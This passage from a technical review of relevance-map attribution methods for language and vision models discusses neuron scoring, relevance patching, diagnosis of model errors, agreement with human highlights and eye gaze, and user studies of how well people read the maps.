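- **The 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues** has the same weakness in its relevance scores, but its gradients still depend on the chosen class.
- **Attention rollout** ignores the final matrix altogether. Scrambling that matrix changes every prediction and leaves the map exactly as it was.

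Passing the test proves little about individual parts of the model. With CP-LRP, for example, scrambling the query and key matrices changes the attention weights and therefore the map, even though CP-LRP never gives the queries and keys any relevance. Gradient × Input is also sensitive to changes in the weights, but in LLaMA 2 its maps were hardly better than random at finding the words whose removal mattered.

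## Scores for internal parts and the diagnosis of model errors

On its way back to the input, relevance passes through every layer, so the pass that colours the words also scores each neuron, attention head and layer. In one respect these scores are easier to test than scores for words. An experimenter can switch off a neuron or replace its activation while the text stays intact, and see whether the output changes as the neuron's relevance suggested. (The altered activation may still be one that the model never meets in normal use.)

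### The ice bear and the candy store

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to trace predictions to single neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model. The model completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and they traced this prediction to neuron 3948 in the feed-forward part of layer 17.

To learn what this neuron responds to, they collected the sentences from Wikipedia summaries that activated it most. They then started AttnLRP from the neuron's activation instead of a logit to find the words in those sentences that had driven it. The words were about cold, such as "coldest" and "freezing". They also looked at which tokens the neuron makes more likely. An active feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so they multiplied this vector by the model's last matrix. The tokens it made more likely included "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing".

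Next, while the model ran, they switched off neuron 3948 and strongly amplified neuron 5687 in layer 18. They had found neuron 5687 by explaining why the model continued "Children love to eat sugar and" with "sweets". The model now placed ice bears in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a third neuron, associated with dryness, produced "desert".

This demonstration is a weak test of the relevance scores. Producing the candy store took two changes at once, and strongly amplifying a neuron can force its topic into the output even if the neuron did not contribute to the original answer. A proper test of neuron 3948's relevance would be to switch off only that neuron, on many prompts, and compare the effect with that of switching off equally active neurons with low scores.

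### Relevance patching

Activation patching tests internal parts more systematically. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies one part's activation from the second run into the first, and measures how the output changes:

effect of part n = L(first run with n copied from the second) − L(first run)

where L is the output of interest, such as the difference between two logits. This measures the effect of the swap directly, but it needs a separate run for every part. Attribution patching, an older shortcut, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each part's activation by the slope of L at the first run:

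estimated effect = (n₂ − n₁) · slope

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' relevance patching (RelP) takes the same amount of computation but replaces the slope with the altered derivative described earlier. LRP multiplies an activation by this derivative to get its relevance.

In the RMSNorm example from the section on normalisation, the vector (1, 7) has a divisor of 5, and the score is the sum of the two outputs, 1.6. If the second run contains (−1, −7), the divisor is the same and the score becomes −1.6, so the true effect is −3.2. The slopes are 0.168 and −0.024, which gives an estimated effect of (−2 × 0.168) + (−14 × −0.024) = 0. LRP's coefficient is 1/5 for both numbers, which gives the correct effect, −16/5 = −3.2. But if the second run contains (2, 14), normalisation cancels the doubling and the true effect is zero. The slopes again give 0, which is now correct, while LRP gives 1.6. The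 LRP coefficient is therefore better only when the swap changes the direction of a vector more than its length.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both shortcuts on sentences such as "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a drink to", where the model should continue with A. The second prompt swapped the two names, which probably changes the vectors' lengths very little. Over 100 pairs of prompts, they measured how well each shortcut's estimates correlated with the results of activation patching. The table shows six of their eight models:

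| Model | Residual stream, slope | Residual stream, RelP | Attention, slope | Attention, RelP | Feed-forward, slope | Feed-forward, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
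| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

RelP correlated better than the slope in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. The improvement was largest for feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 and smallest for attention outputs, where the slope usually did well already. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP was still clearly better than the slope, but its correlations of 0.55 to 0.62 are too low to rely on its score for any single part.

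These results are good evidence for the constant divisor and the identity rule, at least on a task with such closely matched prompts. They don't help to choose between AttnLRP and CP-LRP, because the experiments used LRP rules for normalisation, activation functions and gates, but ordinary derivatives inside attention.

A second experiment used RelP and Integrated Gradients to find the smallest set of parts that lets Pythia-70M choose between singular and plural verbs. The parts were features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active units that are easier to interpret. About 100 features accounted for most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 ordinary neurons to account for half. The sets found with RelP were about as good as those found with Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps for each estimate.

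### Ranking heads and neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), the close relative of AttnLRP from the removal tests, also scores internal parts. Jantsch and colleagues ranked all attention heads and feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then removed the highest-ranked parts or kept only those. As in their test on words, the total is the result of keeping minus the result of removing:

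| Ranking | Factual statements | Two-names task |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.78 | 5.69 |
| Attention heads by size of activation | 92.77 | 92.92 |
| Attribution patching | 81.39 | 84.39 |
| LTP | 123.50 | 86.87 |

LTP was far ahead on factual statements, but on the two-names task it did worse than ranking heads by the size of their activations. Jantsch and colleagues reply that LTP found the important parts sooner. With a tiny fraction of the parts in place, the probability of the correct name rose above 140 per cent of its normal value, then fell as parts that suppress the correct name were added back.

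That rise is also a reason to read the totals with care. If a handful of parts gives the answer more confidently than the whole model, those parts do not reproduce the model's behaviour. A ranking scores higher on this measure if it puts the parts that support the answer first and leaves out the parts that oppose it.

The comparison with activation patching is more informative. Jantsch and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads with both methods on 200 prompts from the two-names task and found a correlation of 0.80. Fourteen of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was 0.905 among the heads that had an effect, but only 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. LTP's scores can therefore be used to identify the few heads that matter, but its ranking of the rest means little.

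LTP also saves a lot of time on long inputs. On reading comprehension it took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching.

For scoring words, content had to get at least half of the credit, but scores for internal parts were best when content got about 20 per cent and queries, keys and gates got the rest. A rule that works well for mapping the input may therefore work poorly for finding the responsible neurons.

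Propagating relevance from a single logit also misses some parts of the model entirely. A head that raises the right answer's probability only by lowering the logits of other answers receives no relevance for this. Propagating from a difference between logits can capture such a head.

### Neurons for one language

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) used AttnLRP to look for neurons that LLaMA2-7B needs for English, Chinese or Vietnamese. It computed each feed-forward neuron's relevance on many texts in each language, then selected neurons by the kurtosis of these scores rather than their average. Kurtosis is high when a neuron's scores are usually ordinary and occasionally extreme. A neuron that scores 5 on half the texts and 3 on the other half has a kurtosis of 1. One that scores 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the others has a kurtosis of about 98, although its average relevance is 400 times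 smaller.

Le and Li selected neurons with a high kurtosis in one language and a low one in the others, set their outputs to zero, and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language:

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 |
| "English" | 0.348 | 0.280 | 0.281 |
| "Chinese" | 0.437 | 0.331 | 0.334 |
| "Vietnamese" | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 |
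| Random, as many as "Vietnamese" | 0.449 | 0.327 | 0.360 |
| Random, as many as "Chinese" | 0.438 | 0.317 | 0.360 |

Removing the "Vietnamese" neurons did much more damage than removing random ones, so these neurons do matter. Le and Li also tried LAPE, an earlier method that selects neurons by how often they are active in a language. Removing the neurons it selected changed no score by more than about 0.012. This supports their claim that a neuron can be active in a language without being necessary for it.

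The evidence that these neurons are specific to one language is much weaker. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 0.25. Removing the "Vietnamese" neurons eliminated the model's entire margin over guessing in Vietnamese, but also about half of its margin in English and two thirds in Chinese. Removing the "English" neurons eliminated about half of the margin in English and three quarters in Vietnamese. Removing the "Chinese" neurons lowered the Chinese score less than removing random neurons did.

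The selection worked better when Le and Li removed the same "Vietnamese" neurons from the chat version of the model. The Vietnamese score fell from 0.407 to 0.287, while the English and Chinese scores each fell by less than 0.03. But when the chat model wrote free-form answers, which another model graded from 1 to 10, removing the "English" neurons lowered the Vietnamese score from 7.0 to 3.2 and the English score only from 8.0 to 5.9.

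### Correcting errors without a reader

Relevance can also guide a correction that needs no human interpretation. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* presents LIME, a method for models that describe things missing from the image. For each token of the answer, LIME adjusts the keys and values in a few small steps so that the image gets more AttnLRP relevance. A penalty keeps the predicted probabilities close to the original ones. LIME then discards the adjustments, and it never changes the model's weights.

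With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image's share of the relevance rose from 0.10 to 0.17. This rise alone proves nothing, because LIME optimises that share. Separate evidence comes from yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, where accuracy rose from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent, compared with 87.0 for the best rival method. In longer descriptions, the share of sentences with an invented object fell from 52 to 42.7 per cent. The descriptions also included fewer of the objects that were there (72 per cent, down from 75.2), so some of this gain may come from less detailed descriptions.

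The relevance assigned to the image therefore seems to have some connection with how the model uses the image. The small lead over methods that don't use LRP suggests that other signals work nearly as well.

### Why a model chose the wrong token

Tan and colleagues wanted to know whether relevance helps people understand errors on ordinary benchmarks, which are longer and messier than sentences about two names. In April 2026 they reported on failures of two small language models, Qwen3-4B on GAIA2 and Qwen3-0.6B on the other benchmarks:

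| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a clean pair | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

Diagnosing each failure required a pair of tokens, a wrong one that the model wrote and a better one it could have written. The wrong token is the first at which the answer leaves a correct path. Four larger language models each proposed a candidate, and people checked the cases in which at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with reported figures, two or more models chose exactly the same token in 56 to 74 per cent of cases, and came within three tokens of each other in 87 to 89 per cent.

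The better token is normally the highest-ranked alternative that puts the answer back on a correct path when it replaces the wrong token. Tan and colleagues looked for it first among the model's own ten most likely tokens, then among those of a larger model, and chose one by hand if both searches failed. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the better token's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable.

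This selection excluded most failures, including about two thirds of those on IFEval and GAIA2, because no single-token replacement corrected the answer. The remaining errors have a definite location and can be fixed by changing one token, so they suit this kind of explanation unusually well. Errors that build up over several steps are mostly missing.

AttnLRP then explained the difference between the two logits. In one case, the user asked for an itinerary for a trip to Japan, in Shakespearean style and without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where " and" would have obeyed the instruction. On a map for this choice, red marks words that count for the comma and blue marks words that count against it, so "commas" in the instruction should be blue. It was blue for the larger Qwen3-4B but not for Qwen3-0.6B.

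Tan and colleagues call this pattern underweighting relevant tokens, and it was the most common on all four benchmarks. The other pattern is overweighting irrelevant tokens, as in the programming task where the model relied on an opening bracket joined to a variable name. Of 20 IFEval cases, 70 per cent showed only underweighting, 5 per cent only overweighting and 25 per cent both.

Whether a reader thinks the model underweighted an instruction depends on what they expected the map to show. If they expected "commas" to be blue and it isn't, they treat the missing colour as the cause of the error. The missing colour could also mean that the instruction affected the prediction through other tokens that had absorbed its influence. Emphasising the instruction and rerunning the model would help to decide between these explanations.

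### Graphs across layers

Some maps didn't help explain the model's error, so Tan and colleagues also drew attribution graphs. Each node is one token position in one layer, with its relevance, and each edge shows how much relevance flows between two nodes. An ordinary backward pass gives the nodes but not the edges, which need a separate pass from every node. To save time, the researchers processed several copies of the same text at once and started each copy's backward pass from a different position. For 252 tokens, 16 copies cut the time from 1.26 seconds to 0.09 but used about 16 times the memory. The researchers then deleted weak nodes and edges, along with anything that didn't lead to the final prediction.

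In one example, the instruction was to repeat a request word for word and then give product names in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request but continued with "First" instead of an opening bracket, with a logit difference of 5.25. The bracket and the word "brackets" were clearly blue on the input map, so the model had not ignored them. The graph shows that relevance for the bracket and for "First" grew at similar rates in the lower layers. At layer 16, the bracket's relevance jumped in magnitude from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First". But "First" then made large contributions in layers 18, 20 and 23 and became the output.

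This shows which layers the competition occurs in, which the input map cannot do. It does not explain why "First" was so strong in the later layers, and Tan and colleagues did not patch those layers to confirm the account.

They also looked for recurring types of graph among 23 cases that the input maps had not explained. Grouping the cases by how relevance grew from layer to layer gave three clusters, one with only three members. Grouping them by where the relevance came from gave completely different groups, so the graphs did not yield a classification of errors.

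The largest shifts in relevance usually came in layers 20 to 26 of a 28-layer model, and Tan and colleagues recommend aiming corrections at the last six to eight layers. But average relevance at the prediction position grew from 0.66 at the embedding to 18.85 at the last layer, so the largest absolute changes would probably come late whatever caused the error.

### AttnLRP and CP-LRP on the same failures

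Tan and colleagues took 60 failures from all four benchmarks and masked the highest-ranked tokens in each until the model no longer preferred the wrong answer. They had to mask 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. Masking succeeded in every case with both LRP methods and in 96.7 per cent of cases with gradients. The ten highest-ranked tokens held 52 per cent of the attribution with AttnLRP, 51 per cent with CP-LRP and 44 per cent with gradients.

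The two LRP methods were thus about equally useful here, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. The test shows that the highlighted tokens supported the error, but not that masking them produced the right answer, because a change to any other output token counted as a success. Tan and colleagues also did not compare the results with masking random tokens, which might sometimes change the output too when the model only narrowly preferred the wrong token.

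### Larger models and later training

The same pairs can be explained in other models. On IFEval, the larger Qwen3 models corrected most of the errors made by the smallest one, and their relevance became more negative, meaning it favoured the better token. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons.

However, much of the shift follows from arithmetic, because relevance scores add up to roughly the difference between the logits, and their total therefore tends to turn negative when the preference reverses. The more useful finding is that the words of the instruction did not count against the error in the smallest model but clearly did in the larger ones.

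Maps of Olmo-3-7B-Think at successive stages of training showed a similar shift, with the biggest change between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of its training on example answers. Tan and colleagues chose cases that the model got wrong at step 1,000, so some improvement afterwards was likely anyway.

### Who read the maps

On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, Tan and colleagues found that the input map alone was informative in most of the selected cases. On MATH, a large share of the cases stayed unexplained even with the graph. In one of these, the model was computing 1.0175 to the power of 20 and got the digit after "1.4" wrong, writing 0 instead of 1. Relevance can show that the model used the 1.0175 and the 20, but not where its multiplication went wrong. Tan and colleagues conclude that the method is informative for some failures but not others, and suggest tracing individual neurons to diagnose arithmetic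 errors.

These verdicts come from the research team, and two of its members checked them. Before discussing their criteria, the two annotators agreed on whether the map, the graph or neither explained a case in 71 per cent of IFEval cases, 50 per cent of MATH cases and 47 per cent of EvalPlus cases. Two people guessing evenly among those three categories would agree a third of the time. The annotators agreed on the pattern behind the error in 39, 40 and 58 per cent of cases, respectively.

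After the discussion, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88 per cent for the first question and 83 per cent for the second. Tan and colleagues report no such figures for the other benchmarks. The rise shows that two specialists can learn to apply the same labels, but both could still be wrong about the model. The study did not test independent readers. The low initial agreement suggests that even people who know the method well may read the same map differently.

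## Agreement between maps and human highlights or gaze

The two annotators of model errors often read the same map differently. A more common kind of test doesn't show people the maps. Researchers ask people to mark the important parts of a text or picture, or record where they look, and then compute how closely a map matches those marks or gaze patterns. These tests measure plausibility, although their results often appear beside removal-based scores as if both measured the same thing.

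### Outlines of objects

For pictures, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). It divides the area that both the map and the human outline cover by the area that at least one of them covers. If the outline covers 8 patches and the map highlights 10, of which 6 are inside the outline, the IoU is 6/12 = 0.5.

In 2020, Chefer and colleagues used this test on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. They counted a pixel as highlighted if its score was above the map's average:

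| Map | IoU (%) | Pixels on the correct side of the outline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 46.4 | 67.8 |
| Attention rollout | 55.4 | 73.5 |
| LRP with the z⁺-rule | 32.9 | 51.1 |
| LRP, last layer's attention map only | 57.9 | 76.3 |
| Gradient × relevance, merged (2020) | 62.0 | 79.7 |

The paper's own method scored highest, but rollout also did fairly well, even though it produces the same map for every class. A map can evidently score well on this test just by highlighting the main object.

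Chefer and colleagues acknowledged that it is unclear what a map should cover. A map that covers the whole object looks better to people, but a classifier may need only a few spots. If it recognises a bird by its beak, a faithful map will highlight the beak and score lower for leaving out the body.

In the earlier example of the boat at sea, a faithful map can agree very poorly with the boat's outline. The classifier's score of 2.5 is spread over 1,024 patches, an average of about 0.0024 per patch. Each of the 700 water patches has a relevance of 0.003, which is above the average, so they all count as highlighted, along with the 8 boat patches. The IoU with the boat's outline is therefore 8/708, or about 0.01. A map that coloured only the boat would have an IoU of 1, although 84 per cent of the classifier's score came from the water.

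### Passages that people marked as reasons

For text, Chefer and colleagues used film reviews in which people had marked the passages that justified the verdict. They took the 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens of each map and computed F1, which combines the share of highlighted tokens that people had marked with the share of marked tokens that the map highlighted. If people marked 40 tokens and all of a map's top ten were among them, F1 would be only 0.4, because the map missed the other 30. The 2020 method's maps had the highest F1 at every number of tokens.

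*UNIREX* (2021), a paper on training models to give reasons, points out a drawback of human highlights. People mark the evidence for the correct label, but the model may have predicted another one. In "It never fails to engage us", a person would probably mark "engage" as evidence that the sentence is positive. If a network misread the sentence as negative because of "fails", its map should highlight "fails" and so disagree with the person's marks.

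People also disagree with each other. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) had three annotators mark evidence for and against claims about climate change. The annotators' average agreement was 0.36 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. With agreement this low, a map's low score against their marks would be weak evidence against the map.

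Brandl and Eberle also compared LRP's highest-scoring tokens with the words people marked in news articles. Their study now covers newer models such as Gemma3 and Qwen3. The models had to decide whether an article contained signs of forced labour. People marked phrases about the workers' experiences, such as "girl describes how her boss". LRP often gave its highest scores to the start marker, the names of people and news agencies ("Reuters", "CNN"), dates and parts of web addresses.

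Part of this difference comes from the format. People mark whole phrases, so 34 to 39 per cent of the tokens they marked were common function words, compared with 12 to 25 per cent for LRP, which scores each token separately. People also never see the start marker, so they cannot highlight it. "Reuters" is harder to judge, because the human highlights cannot show whether the model used the name or LRP overrated it.

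Masking the human highlights generally lowered the models' confidence faster than masking LRP's top tokens, but the comparison was uneven, so this doesn't necessarily mean that LRP was at fault. Brandl and Eberle had ordered the human highlights by testing them on the model and putting the most damaging ones first, while LRP's tokens were ranked without such tests.

### Answers in a text

In question answering, the human mark is the answer itself. Achtibat and colleagues used SQuAD v2, a collection of questions about short passages, and kept the questions that the model answered correctly. They recorded how often the highest-scoring token was part of the answer, and the IoU between the positive scores and the answer:

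| Map | Mixtral 8x7b, top token | Mixtral 8x7b, IoU | Flan-T5-XL, top token | Flan-T5-XL, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Attention rollout | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Gradient × attention, merged (2021) | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| AtMan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

AttnLRP scored much higher than CP-LRP on Mixtral, but only slightly higher on Flan-T5-XL, which has no expert routing. The two measures can also disagree. The 2021 method nearly always ranked an answer token highest, but it assigned so much relevance to the rest of the passage that its IoU on Mixtral was no better than CP-LRP's.

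AtMan, which suppresses the attention to each token and measures the effect, had the best IoU on Mixtral. But it did worse than random when Achtibat and colleagues removed words from film reviews in a test on LLaMA 2. This shows that a method that finds answers well may not do well on other tasks and models, though it doesn't prove that AtMan's maps of Mixtral were unfaithful.

### Where people look

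Marking passages takes time, so some researchers record eye movements instead. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) used webcams to track people's eyes as they looked for answers in English, Spanish and German texts. They measured how often an answer token ranked above another token in the same text, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance. The average was 59 to 73 per cent when tokens were ranked by reading time, and about 67 to 96 per cent when they were ranked by CP-LRP maps of four language models. For attention maps, it was mostly below 65 per cent.

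The CP-LRP maps thus pointed to the answers about as well as the readers' gaze did, or better. Gaze was an imperfect guide because people have to read other words to find an answer, and webcams track gaze imprecisely. In a controlled session, the tracker's accuracy averaged 54 per cent for people without glasses and 20 per cent for people with them.

Brandl and colleagues also ranked five kinds of map by how well they agreed with gaze and, separately, with the marked answers. The two rankings were significantly correlated in 9 of 12 combinations of model and language. However, first-layer attention tended to rank higher for agreement with gaze than with the marked answers, so the choice of human reference can affect which map seems best.

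For pictures, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared three types of network. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which they explained with Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, two methods that weight the activations of its last convolutional layer. For a vision transformer (ViT), they used the 2020 method by Chefer and colleagues. Mamba, which passes a running summary from patch to patch instead of using attention, has its own version of LRP. The gaze data for birds came from 25 people without training in ornithology, and those for chest X-rays from a single radiologist:

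| Pictures | Model and map | Classification accuracy | Overlap with gaze | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 84.5% | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Birds | ViT, 2020 method | 87.6% | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Birds | Mamba, LRP | 84.3% | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 78.5% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 78.5% | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| X-rays | ViT, 2020 method | 81.3% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
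| X-rays | ViT with most weights frozen, 2020 method | 73.8% | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| X-rays | Mamba, LRP | 63.6% | 0.82 | −0.01 |

On X-rays, the least accurate model had the highest overlap with the radiologist's gaze. Freezing most of the vision transformer's weights during training also raised the overlap but lowered accuracy. Stefani and colleagues therefore say they do not consider a model better just because it resembles people.

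They take Mamba's high overlap and near-zero correlation as a sign that its map marks the right region but not the right intensities within it. But a nearly even map, which singles out no region, could produce the same result. For example, if four patches receive 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the gaze and a map gives them 26, 24, 24 and 26 per cent, the overlap is 0.96 by the table's measure (Jensen–Shannon similarity), but the correlation is zero.

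The comparison between networks is also uncertain because each has its own kind of map. Replacing Grad-CAM with Score-CAM raised ResNet-50's overlap on X-rays from 0.55 to 0.74 with the same network. Gaze also doesn't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it, since people look at both. But Stefani and colleagues had to set Mamba's negative relevance, which marks evidence against an answer, to zero before comparing the maps.

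### Training a model to look human

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) describes a training method that makes a network's gradient-based maps more like human ones. The human maps came from ClickMe, a game in which people mark the parts of a picture that help identify the object, so these maps record choices rather than eye movements. The method greatly changed the gradient-based maps of a vision transformer. But the transformer's attention rollout correlated with the human maps at 0.38, compared with 0.393 for a transformer trained without the method.

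The paper suggests that training changed how the transformer uses visual information rather than where it attends. Rollout ignores the values and the feed-forward layers, so it could easily miss such a change. Whether this model came to resemble people more therefore depends on which map is used.

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, did the reverse and trained the attention itself. He adjusted only the attention weights of a vision transformer so that they would match maps of where people look. Rollout then agreed better with human gaze on all five measures, and more so than after training on gaze maps from the wrong pictures. Classification accuracy stayed essentially the same. (A similar procedure on a ResNet-50 lowered the correlation with gaze from 0.39 to 0.11 and the accuracy from 80.3 to 68.7 per cent.)

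Knights regards this as a gain in interpretability. But the transformer's attention maps would look more natural to people whether or not it now classifies pictures for reasons more like a person's, and equal accuracy does not show whether it does.

### What agreement says about a map

High agreement can mean that the model relies on what people rely on and the map shows this correctly, or that the method tends to highlight what people find important regardless of what the model uses. Suppose a classifier recognises ships by the boat in 70 of 100 photographs and by the water in the other 30. A faithful method would highlight the boat in 70 maps, while a method that always highlighted the most prominent object would highlight it in all 100 and so rank higher on agreement with people.

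The bias is worst for the models that most need explaining, those that rely on a shortcut such as a background cue or the numerical rating in the earlier film review. A faithful map of the shortcut looks implausible, so a researcher who selects methods by plausibility will tend to reject the one that reveals the problem. Brandl and Eberle hold that a good explanation should reflect what the model learned even if people find it implausible. Brandl and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations that agreed more closely with gaze were not necessarily more faithful.

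Agreement is more informative when only one part of the input contains the answer. Suppose a passage says that an invented town was founded in 1347, and a model correctly answers "1347". The model cannot have learned the year in training, so it must have used those tokens. We could confirm this by changing the year in the passage and checking that the answer changes too. A map that gives the year no relevance would then be hard to defend. On SQuAD, rollout identified the answer hardly more often than chance, which is a good reason to distrust it for that task.

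SQuAD is not quite as clean a test, because its passages come from Wikipedia and a model may partly remember an answer. Achtibat and colleagues concede that assuming the model relies only on the marked answer is not entirely accurate, but they consider the test good enough to show a trend. The model also needs the question to know which part of the passage to use. A map's IoU falls when it gives relevance to the question's words, even if those words directed attention to the answer. The rate at which the top token falls on the answer is therefore easier to interpret than the IoU.

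Agreement does not measure whether people can read a map, even where it is good evidence of faithfulness, because nobody in these comparisons had to learn anything from one. The term "human-interpretability", which *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) mentions as another name for plausibility, can obscure this. A map that colours exactly the words a reader would have marked anyway may only confirm what the reader already believed about the model. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that such maps helped users spot biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones.

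*UNIREX* includes a small check of the difference between matching human highlights and helping people predict a model's verdict. Annotators saw 50 film reviews with some words highlighted and had to predict the model's verdict on each. Their predictions were well short of fully accurate even when the highlights were the words other people had marked, and so agreed perfectly with human judgement.

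## How well people read relevance maps

To test how readable maps are, researchers show them to people and ask a question with a checkable answer, such as what the model will predict for a new picture or whether the prediction in front of them is wrong. In many studies, researchers also record how long people take, how confident they feel, and how much they like or trust the explanation.

### Why liking and confidence are not enough

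*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) reports that simple heat maps often made people trust a network more without helping them predict its output, and sometimes made their predictions worse. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lai and Tan in which highlighted words raised people's trust in a model even when the highlighting was random.

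People can also prefer the maps of a less accurate model. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, changed how image classifiers learn so that their gradient maps became sparser and more stable. In a study, 65 participants rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. But on ImageNette, a small collection of photographs, this training lowered accuracy from 96.3 to 66.6 per cent, while giving the classifier some resistance to deliberately altered images.

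Confidence is useful only if people are more confident when they are right, and speed matters only if the answers are good. Li points out that even good predictions need a comparison, because people recognise most objects without help. If a network labels 90 per cent of photographs correctly and a person would label 95 per cent correctly, the person can predict the network's label for at least 85 per cent of them just by naming what they show. A study therefore needs to measure how well people predict the network's labels without maps.

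### The CUE study

In March 2025, Labarta and colleagues ran a large experiment to test CUE, their account of how people perceive, comprehend and interpret an explanation. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "tench", a kind of fish, and a reader looks at the heat map. The reader notices a red region, uses what they know about heat maps to work out that red means high relevance, and draws a conclusion about the classifier. According to CUE, that conclusion also depends on the display and on the reader's goals, familiarity with such displays and knowledge of the subject.

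The researchers recruited 455 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, and showed each of them 16 pictures with heat maps. Each participant saw maps from only one method: LRP, Grad-CAM, or LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of altering parts of a picture. The maps used one of three colour schemes. BWR runs from blue through white to red, Coolwarm is a softer version of it, and Cividis suits people with colour vision deficiency. For each picture, participants judged whether the classifier was right and then rated their confidence, effort and efficiency.

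Participants averaged 51.4 per cent accuracy and 73 per cent confidence. The paper's other averages imply that half of the classifier's predictions were correct, so guessing would score 50 per cent. If "the classifier is right" counts as the positive answer, participants accepted about 70 per cent of the correct predictions and almost as many of the wrong ones, 67 per cent.

There is also no sign that a skilled minority read the maps well while everyone else guessed. Participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.2 percentage points, less than the 12.5 expected if they had all answered the 16 questions by tossing a coin. More than half reported intermediate or advanced experience with explanations of AI, although such claims are hard to check on a crowdsourcing site.

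Labarta and colleagues conclude that the colour scheme affects confidence and effort but not accuracy. But their significance tests compare readers with and without visual impairments within each scheme, and the paper reports no direct test of one scheme against another. The 78 readers with impairments, most of them colour-blind, were less confident and reported more effort with all three schemes. On a scale where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means no overlap, the gap in confidence was 0.30 with BWR, 0.46 with Cividis, which is intended for colour-blind readers, and 0.52 with Coolwarm. The two larger gaps are less certain because, although the paper lists the same number of readers for each scheme, their p-values fit a sample about a quarter the size of the one for BWR.

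According to CUE, trouble perceiving a map should lead to trouble interpreting it. The experiment could not really test this, because readers without impairments already scored close to chance, which left readers with impairments little room to do worse.

Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine why accuracy was near chance. The maps may have been unreadable or unfaithful, or the task may have been unsuitable. For example, if a classifier mistakes a carp for a tench based on the fish itself, a perfectly faithful map colours the fish, just as it would for a real tench. The paper describes no group without maps, so it is unclear whether the maps helped slightly or did harm. The classifiers were convolutional networks, so the result is limited evidence about transformers.

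### Predicting a network after seeing LRP maps

Alqaraawi and colleagues compared people who saw LRP maps with people who saw no maps. Their 64 participants, who had technical backgrounds, predicted whether a convolutional network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. For each prediction, they could study 12 similar photographs with the network's output, and half of the participants also saw LRP maps of these examples. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph, so the maps could help only if people learned something from them that they could apply to it.

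Participants with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounted to less than one extra photograph out of 14. Confidence was about the same with and without maps.

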